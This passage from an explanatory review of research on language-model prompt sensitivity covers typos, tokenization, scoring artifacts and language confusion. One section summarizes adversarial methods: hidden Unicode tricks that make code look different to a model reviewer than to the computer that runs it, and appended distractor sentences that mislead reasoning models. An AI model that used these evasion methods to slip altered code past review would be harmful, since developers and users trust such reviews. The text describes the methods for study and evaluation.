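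This matters for the study's conclusion that proprietary models are more sensitive than open ones. The proprietary models' accuracy varied by more than the chosen threshold within all 15 categories of prompt, while most of the open models exceeded it in only six. Ismithdeen and colleagues attribute this to proprietary models following instructions more closely. But when prompts had bad grammar, misspellings or odd capital letters, which change the meaning less, the open models lost accuracy, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were largely unaffected, apart from a drop with one of the five prompts. So which group looks more robust depends on whether the test rewards ignoring a change or responding to it.

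### Irrelevant sentences

Extra text can worsen a model's answers even when the original request is unchanged. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* cites an experiment by Bolton and colleagues in which distracting sentences lowered performance on clinical questions by 20% for Llama-2-7B and 38% for Mistral. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more stable.

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, tested whether reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, are also affected. They used an automated search to find additions to mathematics problems that made DeepSeek V3, a cheaper non-reasoning model, answer incorrectly. The search succeeded on 574 of the 1,618 problems, and 114 of the altered problems also misled DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Human reviewers found that only 60% of the altered problems kept their original meaning.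 R1 answered about 80% of those incorrectly.

Rajeev and colleagues selected from these results three sentences that can be added to the end of any problem: advice about saving money, trivia about how much cats sleep, and a question that suggests a number as the answer. They tested the sentences on 225 problems with R1 and with a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. The table shows how many times more often the models erred when a sentence was added than on the unchanged problems. It is based on the assumption that the published results list the sentences in the same order as the paper's examples.

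| Addition | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about saving | 1.7 times | 1.94 times |
| Trivia about cats | 1.0 times | 1.24 times |
| Suggested number | 2.0 times | 1.24 times |
| At least one of the three causes an error | 3.0 times (4.5% against 1.5%) | 2.83 times (8.0% against about 2.8%) |

If the order is right, the cat trivia had no effect on R1 and little on the smaller model, although according to the paper's summary it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The summary also reports an overall increase of more than 300%, but a rise from 1.5% to 4.5% is an increase of 200%.

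Even this tripling may be due in large part to repeated tries. The combined figure counts a problem if any of the three additions leads to an error, so the model has three chances to fail. If R1 tried each unchanged problem three times, with an independent 1.5% chance of error each time, it would fail at least once on 1 − 0.985³, or 4.4%, of them. The same calculation gives about 8.2% for the smaller model. These figures almost match the reported rates. Real errors tend to cluster on hard problems, however, so repeated tries would often fail on the same problems and the expected figures would be lower. The added sentences may therefore still have some effect. A fair comparison would give the unchanged problem the same number of tries.

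The suggested number has the best individual result on R1, and repeated tries don't affect that figure. But doubling from 1.5% means only three or four more errors in 225 problems. A suggested answer is also more relevant than a fact about cats, since a reader could reasonably take it as a hint.

The additions also made some responses longer, which takes more time and money even when the answer is right. Responses grew to more than twice their original length in 6.0% of cases for OpenAI's o3-mini, 9.9% for its o1, 16.2% for R1 and 32.5% for the smaller model. There is no matching figure for repeated runs of the unchanged problem, so it is unclear how much of the extra length the added sentences caused.

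### Hidden characters in program code

In *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, Wen, Zhu and Chen (2024) changed program code in ways that a human reviewer would not see on the screen. Some changes reversed the stored text, which still appeared in the normal order. Others inserted invisible characters, added letters that the display deletes, or replaced letters with identical-looking ones from elsewhere in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character.

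Three OpenAI models each received 300 pieces of JavaScript code, each with a description of what the code should do. The models had to answer in one word whether the code matched its description, and the correct answer was always "yes". All three models answered every unaltered case correctly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the changes affected 20% and 100% of the eligible characters.

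| Change | GPT-3.5, June 2023 | GPT-3.5, January 2024 | GPT-4o, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed text | 72.7 → 16.3 | 46.3 → 22.0 | 0.7 → 2.3 |
| Invisible characters | 65.7 → 47.7 | 66.3 → 56.7 | 1.3 → 0 |
| Deleted letters | 60.3 → 15.3 | 34.7 → 11.3 | 0.7 → 1.3 |
| Look-alike letters | 86.7 → 67.7 | 84.0 → 64.3 | 1.0 → 0.3 |

The GPT-3.5 models generally did worse as the number of hidden changes grew. GPT-4o did badly regardless of the amount of change. It answered "yes" to only 51 of the 6,000 altered prompts, and its results were as low at the 20% level as at 100%. Look-alike letters seem to harm the older models least, but the comparison is uneven because only some letters have an identical-looking substitute, so this method changed fewer characters at each level.

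GPT-4o's result could mean that it failed to understand the code, or that it noticed the hidden characters and rejected the code because of them. Wen and colleagues think it more likely that the model noticed them, and suggest that OpenAI had added a fixed safeguard. They also acknowledge that their design can't establish why the model answered "no". The model had to answer in one word, so it could have given the same answer whether it detected the hidden characters or was confused.

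The correct answer is debatable because the code on the screen matches the description, but the stored code may not run at all. "Yes" is right if the task is to judge what a programmer sees, but "no" may be the better answer if the task is to judge what a computer would execute. The experiment also contained no code that failed to match its description, so it can't show whether the GPT-3.5 models understood the altered code better than GPT-4o or were just more inclined to answer "yes".

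In a security review, a false rejection is usually less dangerous than a false approval. Wen and colleagues describe a case in which a model checks altered code and a later copying step strips out the hidden characters, so the program that runs differs from the text the model approved. They didn't measure how often this would happen, because they never asked the models to find a security flaw.

### Is the sensitivity in the models or in the scoring?

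Hua and colleagues tested their objection to rigid scoring by scoring the same models on the same questions in two ways. The conventional method for multiple-choice questions compared the probabilities of the listed options. In the alternative, the model wrote an answer and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether it meant the same as the correct one. The 12 prompt templates differed in the wording of the instruction, the labels of the options and how they asked for a response.

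The difference was greatest on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Under the conventional method, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, ranged from 25%, the rate expected from random guessing among four options, to 90% depending on the template. With the language model as judge, average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation fell from 28 percentage points to about half a point. Gemma could evidently answer most of the questions correctly, but its option probabilities under some templates did not reflect this.

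The models' rankings also became more consistent across templates. The next table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order under both templates and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Both columns use the same four open models.

| Benchmark | Option probabilities | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
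| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

When Hua and colleagues added three proprietary models, the correlation on GPQA Diamond rose to 0.90. Rankings are easier to reproduce when models differ greatly in ability, so this higher figure is less informative about models of similar ability. Among the four open models, the ranking on GPQA Diamond depended considerably on the template.

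The objection is to crude scoring, and it doesn't depend on using a language model as the judge. For MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either the program or the judge. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge also made little difference. Human annotators closely agreed with the judge.

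This objection applies directly to the layout effects that Sclar and colleagues reported, but it is weaker against the experiments above, as the table shows.

| Experiment | Reported effect | Scoring | Could rigid scoring explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* | Valid responses fell by 5 to 6 points after a change of structure | Validity, format and similarity of text | Partly: a correct diagnosis in different words can get a lower similarity score |
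| Xie and colleagues | Standard deviation of 9 to 14 points out of 100 | Language model as judge | No, but the judge had orders to spread out its grades |
| Ismithdeen and colleagues | Accuracy differed by up to 15% | A program extracted the chosen letter | Unlikely: in a manual check of two models, the program agreed with a human reading over 99% of the time |
| Rajeev and colleagues | Errors rose from 1.5% to 4.5% | A model compared the answer with the correct one | Unlikely, but repeated tries could explain much of the rise |
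| Wen and colleagues | GPT-4o's correct answers fell from 100% to about 1% | One word, "yes" or "no" | No: the answer changed, though the format hid the reason |

Hua and colleagues tested only changes of template, so their experiment offers no direct evidence about typos, irrelevant sentences or hidden characters. Some sensitivity to the template also remained in their data after better scoring. For each of the six benchmarks, human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, at least one template led to a correct answer and at least one to a wrong answer. The share was 12% for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 48% for GPQA Diamond.

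On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's total accuracy barely changed, but 7 of the 50 questions in the human check had mixed results. Gains and losses evidently cancelled out.

The 27% doesn't mean that a single change of template alters the result 27% of the time, since one exception among 12 answers is enough for a question to count. Hua and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, from which the rate for a single change can be bounded. If A is the share of template pairs that give the same result and C is the agreement expected by chance, then

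κ = (A − C) / (1 − C), so 1 − A = (1 − κ)(1 − C).

With two possible results, correct and wrong, C is at least 0.5. Over all six benchmarks κ was 0.813, so the share of pairs that disagree, 1 − A, is at most 0.187 × 0.5, or about 9%. It is at least 4%, because a question with mixed results must have at least 11 disagreeing pairs out of 66. This share is the same quantity as PromptSensiScore, and its upper bound is just under 0.1, the limit below which Zhuo and colleagues consider a model highly robust. For Gemma-2 on GPQA Diamond, the range is 8% to 16%. Some of these disagreements may come from chance rather than the template.

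## Why do small changes move the output?

Better scoring removes some of the apparent sensitivity, and the rest comes from the model itself. A small edit changes the tokens, which changes the model's activations and can change the probability of the next token. Most research on this uses small open models, because researchers can inspect their activations.

### One letter, different tokens

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is a single token. The typo "youneg" isn't in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer cuts it into "you" and "neg".

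Models often answer correctly despite a typo. Tsuji and colleagues gave models dictionary definitions, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word, in this case "cygnet". For each model, they kept only the definitions it answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the token that mattered most for the answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 86% for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, to 93% for the 9-billion version and to 95% for the 27-billion version.

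A typo changes both the text and how the tokenizer splits it into tokens. To isolate the effect of the split, Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, kept every character the same but forced a different split, for example "prob" and "able" instead of "probable". Tokenizers produce one standard split of any text, so the models had not been trained on the alternatives. The models' answers usually still addressed the task, but they changed even though the text was identical. OLMo-2-7B, an open model, failed more programming problems with nonstandard splits, but it also solved a few that it had failed with the standard one.

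The model has to rebuild a split word from its pieces. It processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traced the rebuilding in Llama-2-7B. In the second layer, a component called attention carries information from the first piece of the word to the last, and another component combines the two into something close to the hidden state of the whole word. Busigin and Pinter took the attention output from a word that the model had rebuilt successfully and copied it into a run where the model had failed. This closed 53% of the gap between failure and success.

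Whether the model can rebuild a split word depends on the pieces, in a way that a person wouldn't guess. The model handles "ad" + "vanced" almost like the whole word, and predicts "technology" next. After "advance" + "d", which looks like a more natural split, it predicts "raft" or "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". Busigin and Pinter ranked split words by how closely their late hidden state matched that of the whole word. The most probable next token was the same as for the whole word 78% of the time in the top fifth, and 24% of the time in the bottom fifth. These words were tested alone, and a full sentence would give the model more clues.

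In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case of one token per character. On four sets of multiple-choice questions, Gemma-2-9B lost 4 to 8 percentage points of accuracy and Qwen2.5-7B lost 2 to 9, but Llama-3.2-3B lost 31 to 36. The original words were detectable in the hidden states, and removing them from the early layers made the answers much worse, so the models evidently rebuild the words and use them. But the amount of rebuilding doesn't explain the differences between models, because Llama recovered more of the original tokens than Qwen (56% to 71%, compared with 51% to 55%) and still lost far more accuracy.

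If broken-up words were the main problem, changing the tokenizer should fix it. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 14 models of about a billion parameters with the same design, starting values and data sources but different tokenizers. The questions were easy, such as the capital of France, and native speakers of five languages wrote the altered versions. The table shows the share of its original accuracy that a model lost, which is the same ratio as the performance drop rate. The names in the table refer to tokenizers taken from existing models, not to the models themselves.

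| Tokenizer | Spelling and grammar errors, English | Typos and other noise, English | Typos and other noise, other languages | Decorative characters, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 8% | 10% | 18% | 51% |
| ByT5 | 4% | 14% | 18% | 53% |
| XGLM | 10% | 12% | 22% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 16% | 19% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 | 11% | 15% | 24% | 59% |
| Average of all 14 | 11% | 15% | 21% | 53% |

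ByT5 uses bytes, the small units in which computers store characters, instead of word pieces, so a typo changes a byte or two and leaves the rest of the sequence unchanged. This helped with spelling and grammar errors. With English noise, however, the ByT5 model lost 14%, against an average of 15%, so much of the damage probably comes from the altered spelling itself rather than from how the tokenizer splits the word. XGLM does well with decorative characters because it converts them to ordinary letters before tokenizing, but a model with this tokenizer can't write those characters.

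Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer affects robustness more than model size does. Versions with the same tokenizer and 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22% on average. Size made a clear difference only for noise, which fits with the larger Gemma models' better results on typos.

### How far can a different hidden state move a probability?

New tokens lead to new hidden states. Liu and Chu used calculus to relate the change in the hidden state to the change in the next token's probability. Suppose that two prompts have the same meaning. At some layer their hidden states are h₀ and h₁, and the difference between them is Δh = h₁ − h₀. Let y be a possible next token, usually the letter of the correct answer, and π(y | h) its probability given hidden state h. Then

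log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · Δh.

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list that gives, for each number in the hidden state, how quickly the log probability changes as that number increases. The dot means that one multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the model's output as a straight slope around h₀ and ignores any curve. A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, then limits the right-hand side:

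|∇log π(y | h₀) · Δh| ≤ ‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖Δh‖.

The double bars stand for the norm, or length, of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. In words, the estimated change is at most the steepness of the slope times the distance between the hidden states.

The estimated change can be much smaller than the bound. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and the gradient is (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5. If Δh is (−3, 4), its length is 5 and the bound is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The estimated change is −0.9 − 1.6 = −2.5, so the probability falls to about a twelfth of what it was. If Δh is (4, 3), its length and the bound are the same, but the estimated change is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 because moving the hidden state in that direction doesn't affect the estimate for this token.

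The actual change can also be larger than the bound, because the bound applies only to the approximation. Where the gradient is zero, for instance, the bound is also zero, but the output may still change a few steps further on. A Taylor approximation is reliable only for small steps, and Liu and Chu measured distances of up to about 70 in Llama-3.2-3B without showing that this is small enough. They acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors.

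### What happens to the hidden states

Liu and Chu applied the formula to 11 open models with at most 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. From the early layers to the late ones, the gradient shrank, but the distance between equivalent prompts grew enough that the product of the two increased. They contrast this with ResNet, an image classifier, which moved pictures of the same kind closer together through most of its layers. In their view, language models are sensitive because they move prompts with the same meaning farther apart.

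The comparison between ResNet and the language models is weaker than it sounds because Liu and Chu measured distance differently in each. They scaled ResNet's vectors to length 1 first, so that only direction counted, but left the language models' vectors unscaled. If hidden states get longer from layer to layer, the unscaled distance between two of them grows even when the angle between them stays the same.

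Using the growth of the bound as an explanation also has a problem. Two prompts produce one difference in the final probability, whichever layer a researcher uses to calculate the bound. If the bound held exactly at every layer, the smallest value would set the limit on that difference, and the larger values in later layers would add no information.

Jain and colleagues provide some evidence that models learn to group equivalent inputs. They measured how far typos or a nonstandard division into tokens moved OLMo-2-7B's hidden state at different points in training. In the layers they show, the displacement shrank on average as training went on, except in the last layer, where it grew. That layer differs from the one before it only by a rescaling step. The shrinkage is evidence against Liu and Chu's suggestion that models can only learn each wording separately. It is compatible with the growth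 Liu and Chu found from early to late layers of finished models, because Jain and colleagues compared the same layer at different times.

### Which changes move the hidden state most?

With one to three edits per prompt, typos usually moved the hidden state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capital letters and punctuation, and then by paraphrases that replaced single words. Liu and Chu attribute this to typos breaking up tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most of them intact. Within the template, moving the answering instruction from the end to the beginning had a larger effect than inserting one word, such as "below".

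It is less certain whether reordering moves the hidden state more than synonyms do, because the paper contradicts itself. The main text says that it does and shows the result for Qwen1.5-4B, though its comparison counts the small insertions as reordering. The appendix says that synonyms had the larger effect in every model and dataset.

A larger shift in the hidden state need not produce a larger change in the output. Liu and Chu found that spelling errors shifted hidden states more than paraphrases did, but when Chatterjee and colleagues measured probabilities directly with POSIX, paraphrases affected Llama-2-7b more. The two studies used different models and edits, so both results can be right, but hidden-state distances do not reliably predict which changes will alter an answer.

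Liu and Chu's appendix contains a clearer example, in which they repeated the calculation with a digit as the target token instead of an answer letter. The bound was higher for digits than for letters, but the actual change in log probability was much lower.

### Why templates matter so much

Liu and Chu fitted a regression that predicts a token's logit (its raw score before softmax) from the template and the question, then measured how much of the variation in logits each explained. The template explained more than the question in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2.

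One possible reason is that the templates end differently. Some end with "Answer:", after which a letter is the obvious next token, while others stop after the last option, where the model could just as easily begin a sentence or a new line. The logit of the correct letter will differ between the two even if the model would eventually choose the same option. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so a template that raises all of them equally doesn't change any probability. The result shows that templates strongly affect raw scores, but not that they affect the model's choice of option more than the question does.

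### Forcing the hidden states together

Liu and Chu also tested whether the distance between hidden states causes sensitivity. They ran prompt A, replaced its hidden state at one layer with the one from prompt B, ran the remaining layers, and compared the result with prompt B's normal output. The table shows the average difference in log probability for Qwen1.5-4B on science questions. The last column converts this difference into a ratio of probabilities, assuming natural logarithms.

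| Where the replacement took place | Difference in log probability | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 2.49 | 12 |
| A quarter of the way through the layers | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters of the way | 0.73 | 2.1 |

The same pattern appeared in all 11 models. It shows that the difference between the prompts passes through the hidden state, but this result was almost inevitable because, after the replacement, the model is partly processing prompt B and is being compared with prompt B. The later the replacement, the fewer layers remain in which traces of prompt A can have an effect. The experiment doesn't show that prompts with naturally closer hidden states produce more stable answers.

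The correlation between the bound and PromptSensiScore, which counts changes in correctness, is better evidence for that. However, the correlation holds within series of related models, and each series had only two or three members. These experiments don't show whether the pattern continues in much larger models.

### Interactions between words

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* measures the joint effects of words to identify which parts of a question the model has started to treat differently. Those parts can't be identified from the distance between hidden states alone. An interaction is the part of an effect that appears only when every word in a group is present. For example, in "He is a green hand", "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither word means alone.

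The calculation begins with a score v, the log odds of the correct token: v = ln [p / (1 − p)], where p is the token's probability. The researchers hide some of the words behind a mask token and record how v changes. For a pair of words the interaction is

I(green, hand) = v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither),

where each v is the score when only the words in brackets are visible. If the four scores were 1.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the interaction would be 1.2. For larger groups the formula adds and subtracts the scores of all the smaller groups in the same way. The full method also includes effects that need any one of several words, such as "terrible" or "awful" in a bad review.

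According to a theorem in the paper, these effects add up exactly to the model's score for every masked version of the input. The same would be true of any function, because n words give 2ⁿ masked versions and 2ⁿ effects, so the theorem isn't strong evidence that the model works this way. The more meaningful finding is that the largest 3% to 5% of the effects were enough to reproduce the scores closely.

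The metric, Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity (IPS), compares the effects under two templates that differ only in details such as capital letters. It first scales the effects so that the largest has size 1, and keeps those above 0.1 under at least one template. For each of these it computes

|I₁ − I₂| / [(|I₁| + |I₂|) / 2],

where I₁ and I₂ are the scaled effects under the two templates. IPS is the average over effects, pairs of templates and questions. It ranges from 0, when nothing changes, to 2.

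In one example, a model had to say which of four animals does not lay eggs. When "Answers" in the template became "ANSWERS", the model switched from the correct answer, dogs, to chickens. The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, going from 0.62 to 0.61, for a score of about 0.03. The joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06, for a score of 2. Any change of sign gives a score of exactly 2, so a weak effect that falls just below zero counts as much as a strong one that reverses completely.

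### Results for 50 open models

On multiple-choice questions, IPS ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the best score is high. If the signs of the effects under two templates were unrelated, half of the effects would change sign and score 2, so the average would be at least 1. When a model's answer changed between templates, about half the large effects did change sign, and only 3% to 7% kept their sign and roughly their size. Most large effects were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. The contributions of a question's words can therefore change considerably without changing the answer, although many of these changes evidently cancel out.

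IPS was lower for models that were trained to follow instructions, had more parameters, or had a dense design, in which every parameter takes part in every calculation. It was also lower when the prompt included at least one worked example. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of several subnetworks, had a higher IPS than dense models even when the number of active parameters was similar. The paper suggests that a small change in the template may send the input to different subnetworks, which is plausible but untested.

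The effect of size conflicts with the PromptSensiScore and POSIX results, in which larger models were not reliably less sensitive. Those experiments covered far fewer models and used different prompts. Larger models may also process a question more consistently without always giving more consistent answers.

All four factors mainly stabilized interactions between a few words, which were already the most stable. Interactions that involved more than two thirds of the words remained highly unstable. The paper concludes that models represent complex patterns unreliably, but some of the instability may come from how the interactions are calculated. The effect of a pair combines four scores, while the effect of a group of ten words combines 1,024. If each score varied independently by a similar amount, the typical error would be 16 times as large for the group of ten as for the pair, even if the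 model handled complex patterns as well as simple ones.

The number of combinations also limits the method to short inputs. The question about eggs has nine words and four one-word options, so it requires 2¹³, or 8,192, masked versions for each template. For longer inputs, researchers have to merge words into phrases or leave some words out.

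## Why do models answer in the wrong language, and is that a security risk?

A small change can make a token from another language the most probable one, and the rest of the reply may continue in that language. A reply partly or wholly in the wrong language is called language confusion. Bilingual people also mix languages, which linguists call code-switching, but they usually do it in ways their listeners expect.

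### Counting replies in the wrong language

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Language Confusion Benchmark, 7,100 prompts covering 15 languages. In the monolingual part, a user expects a reply in the language they wrote in. In the cross-lingual part, an English prompt asks for a reply in another language.

Software identifies the language of each line of a reply. The line-level pass rate (LPR) is the share of replies in which every line is in the right language. The word-level pass rate (WPR) then looks for stray foreign words, but only in replies that passed the line test:

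LPR = replies without a wrong-language line / all replies

WPR = replies without a wrong-language line or word / replies without a wrong-language line

If 80 of 100 replies pass the line test and four of those 80 contain a stray English word, the LPR is 80% and the WPR is 76/80, or 95%. Because the WPR counts only replies that pass the line test, it can be high even when the LPR is very low. If a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and the other entirely in Arabic, its LPR is 1% and its WPR is 100%.

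The word test also misses some errors, such as a French word in a German sentence, because it checks languages with a Latin script only for characters from other scripts. In languages with a non-Latin script, it looks for English words.

The table shows average pass rates for some of the 12 models tested, all from 2023 and 2024. The Command models come from Cohere, whose researchers built the benchmark. The WPR covers only languages with non-Latin scripts.

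| Model | Monolingual LPR | Cross-lingual LPR | Monolingual WPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Instruct | 48.3% | 38.4% | 97.9% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0% | 30.3% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0% | 81.4% | 99.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 73.0% | 69.0% | 73.7% |
| Command R | 98.6% | 68.1% | 96.3% |
| Command R+ (August 2024) | 99.3% | 95.4% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% | 99.7% |

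The averages hide large differences between languages. Llama 3 passed on 95.5% of the Portuguese prompts but none of the Korean ones, because it tended to answer those in English. Llama 3.1 passed on all the Korean prompts.

The way a prompt asks for a language also matters. Command R's cross-lingual LPR was about 85% when the request stood apart from the task, as in "Respond in French", and 69% when it was part of a sentence such as "Write an essay in Korean". The two groups contained different prompts, so the placement may not explain the whole gap. Complex prompts were harder for every model. GPT-4 Turbo's cross-lingual LPR was over 96% on prompts from two simpler sources but 78% on the complex ones, which had a median length of 159 words. Marchisio and colleagues attribute the drop to complexity rather than length, because they found no clear pattern when they sorted the prompts by length.

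### Language Confusion Entropy

A pass rate treats a reply with one stray line the same as a reply that is entirely in the wrong language. Chen, Li and colleagues wanted a finer measure and proposed Language Confusion Entropy. Let p be the share of the generated text that is in a given language. The score is

H = −Σ (1 − p) ln p − Σ p ln p,

where the first sum runs over the expected languages and the second over the unexpected ones. For the benchmark, both the language of the instruction and the requested language count as expected. This is a different quantity from the sensitivity score described earlier, which is an entropy over the answers to paraphrases.

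Three constructed cases show how the formula behaves.

| Request | Languages in the reply | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| German prompt, German reply expected | 40% German; Spanish, French and Dutch 20% each | 0.6 × 0.916 + 3 × 0.2 × 1.609 | 1.52 |
| English prompt that asks for German | 50% English, 50% German | 2 × 0.5 × 0.693 | 0.69 |
| English prompt that asks for German | 100% English | 0 × ln 1, with German left out | 0 |

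The new formula works as intended in the first case. It raises the ordinary entropy of 1.33 to 1.52 because the expected language makes up less than half of the reply.

In the second case, the score is well above zero even though nothing in the reply counts as unexpected. The formula gives the same score whether the reply is a mistake or a German translation with the English original beside it, as the user wanted.

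The third reply was entirely in the wrong language, yet it gets the best possible score, 0, if the program lists only the languages it detects, because German then drops out of the sum. Strictly, the formula has no finite value here, because the share of German is zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A reply with 1% German and 99% English would score 4.56, which is far worse, even though it contains some of the requested language.

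This probably happened in the published results. None of Llama 2's replies to Korean prompts passed the line test, but its line-level entropy for Korean is only 0.05. GPT-4 Turbo passed on 96% of Indonesian prompts, but its entropy there is higher, at 0.23. English was not an expected language for the Korean prompts, but the term for an unexpected language, −p ln p, is also zero when that language fills the whole reply.

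Chen, Li and colleagues interpret the score as a model's uncertainty about which language to use, and argue that it can reveal hidden confusion in replies that pass. But they compiled the distributions by identifying the languages in the finished text, so the score describes the mix of languages the model wrote, not the probabilities it assigned while writing. If every line of a reply is in the right language, the line-level distribution contains only that language and can't reveal hidden confusion.

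Even so, languages and models with higher entropy usually had a lower pass rate (LPR). Across 14 languages and eight models from 2023 and 2024, the rank correlation between line-level entropy and LPR was −0.83. All eight models had higher average entropy when they were supposed to reply in a different language from the instruction. It rose from 0.04 to 0.10 for GPT-4 Turbo and from 0.12 to 0.46 for Llama 3. LPR also fell, so this finding doesn't depend on the peculiarities of the entropy formula.

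The word-level scores are less trustworthy. For monolingual prompts, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.87 in French and 0.98 in Portuguese but 0.01 in Korean, although it passed the line test on at least 98% of prompts in all three. This is probably because the software can't always identify the language of a single word, since French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese share many short words and similar spellings. Chen, Li and colleagues report that models confuse languages with non-Latin scripts more, but the word-level scores often show the opposite. Their list of these languages also includes Vietnamese and Indonesian, which use the Latin alphabet.

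### Why models switch languages

One cause is random sampling. Many systems draw the next token from a nucleus, the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose combined probability reaches a set level, such as 75%. Marchisio and colleagues examined Command R's replies to 15 Chinese prompts and found nine points where it switched to English. At these points the nucleus contained 3.6 tokens on average and the entropy was 1.23, compared with 1.6 tokens and 0.36 elsewhere. When several tokens are about equally probable, there is a real chance that the system will pick one from the wrong language. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered Command R's monolingual word-level pass rate (WPR) from 97.2% to 86.5%.

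Nine switches are a small sample, and chance can't explain every switch. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined Qwen3-8B on text chosen to provoke confusion. At points where a token from another language was among the candidates, that token was the most probable one 57% of the time, so greedy decoding would have chosen it too. A token in the right language was among the top three 99% of the time, so the model usually had a suitable continuation available but ranked it too low.

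Training can produce this ranking. Marchisio and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions trained to follow instructions. On Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese prompts, the average LPR fell from 98.5% for the Llama 2 base model to 6.0% for the instruction-trained version. For Llama 3 it fell from 94.7% to 12.1%. Command R rose from 85.9% to 99.6%, so instruction training alone doesn't explain the drop. Marchisio and colleagues suspected that the Llama training data contained too much English, and tested this by training the Command R base model in different ways.

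| Treatment of the Command R base model | Monolingual LPR | Monolingual WPR | Cross-lingual LPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 98.7% | 1.1% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 99.0% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| Instruction training in English | 77.8% | 96.2% | 78.3% |
| Instruction training with 10% other languages | 98.3% | 95.5% | 78.2% |
| The same, then multilingual preference training | 98.9% | 93.4% | 89.4% |

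English-only training made monolingual confusion worse, and replacing a tenth of the data with other languages almost eliminated it at the line level. This did not help with cross-lingual prompts, perhaps because the model mainly needs to understand the English instruction. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour responses that people or other models rate more highly, improved the line-level results but led to more stray words in the wrong language.

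*Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) identifies the lack of an explicit penalty for bad examples as another gap in training. Ordinary fine-tuning only rewards a model for reproducing good ones. In two experiments, mixed-language text became steadily more probable during fine-tuning, even though that was not the goal.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedies leave the model unchanged. Lowering the temperature helps with stray words. Worked examples in the prompt helped the base model greatly, but they can also make confusion worse. A single example raised the cross-lingual LPR of the finished Command R from 68.1% to 82.9% but lowered its monolingual LPR from 98.6% to 68.3%. The examples were in different languages from the expected reply, which may have harmed the performance of a model that no longer needed them. Beam search, which keeps several partial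 replies and chooses the most probable one at the end, reduced stray words but made cross-lingual line errors more common as the number of candidates grew. Developers who apply one of these remedies to every request may therefore cause a different kind of confusion from the one they fix.

The Language Confusion Gate adds a filter that blocks tokens from unwanted groups of languages as the model writes. The Qwen result explains why this can work, since a suitable token usually ranks close behind the blocked one. Blocking only mistakes is difficult because legitimate text can mix scripts or languages. For example, a Japanese article about "AI" properly contains Latin letters, and a language lesson needs two languages.

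*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) traces switches into the wrong language to particular internal components and proposes editing some of the model's neurons. Intervening at the points where the switches begin substantially reduced confusion.

Other remedies add the missing penalty. *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* reduced confusion with three further rounds of ORPO, a training method that raises the probability of a preferred response and lowers that of a rejected one. *TLPO* (2026) points out that a rejected reply can contain correct facts and useful reasoning as well as a few foreign words, so penalizing the whole reply discourages all of it. TLPO therefore applies its training signal to individual tokens. The paper also notes that earlier work with ORPO measured only question answering,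 so those results don't show whether the training harmed other abilities.

### Mixing languages while reasoning

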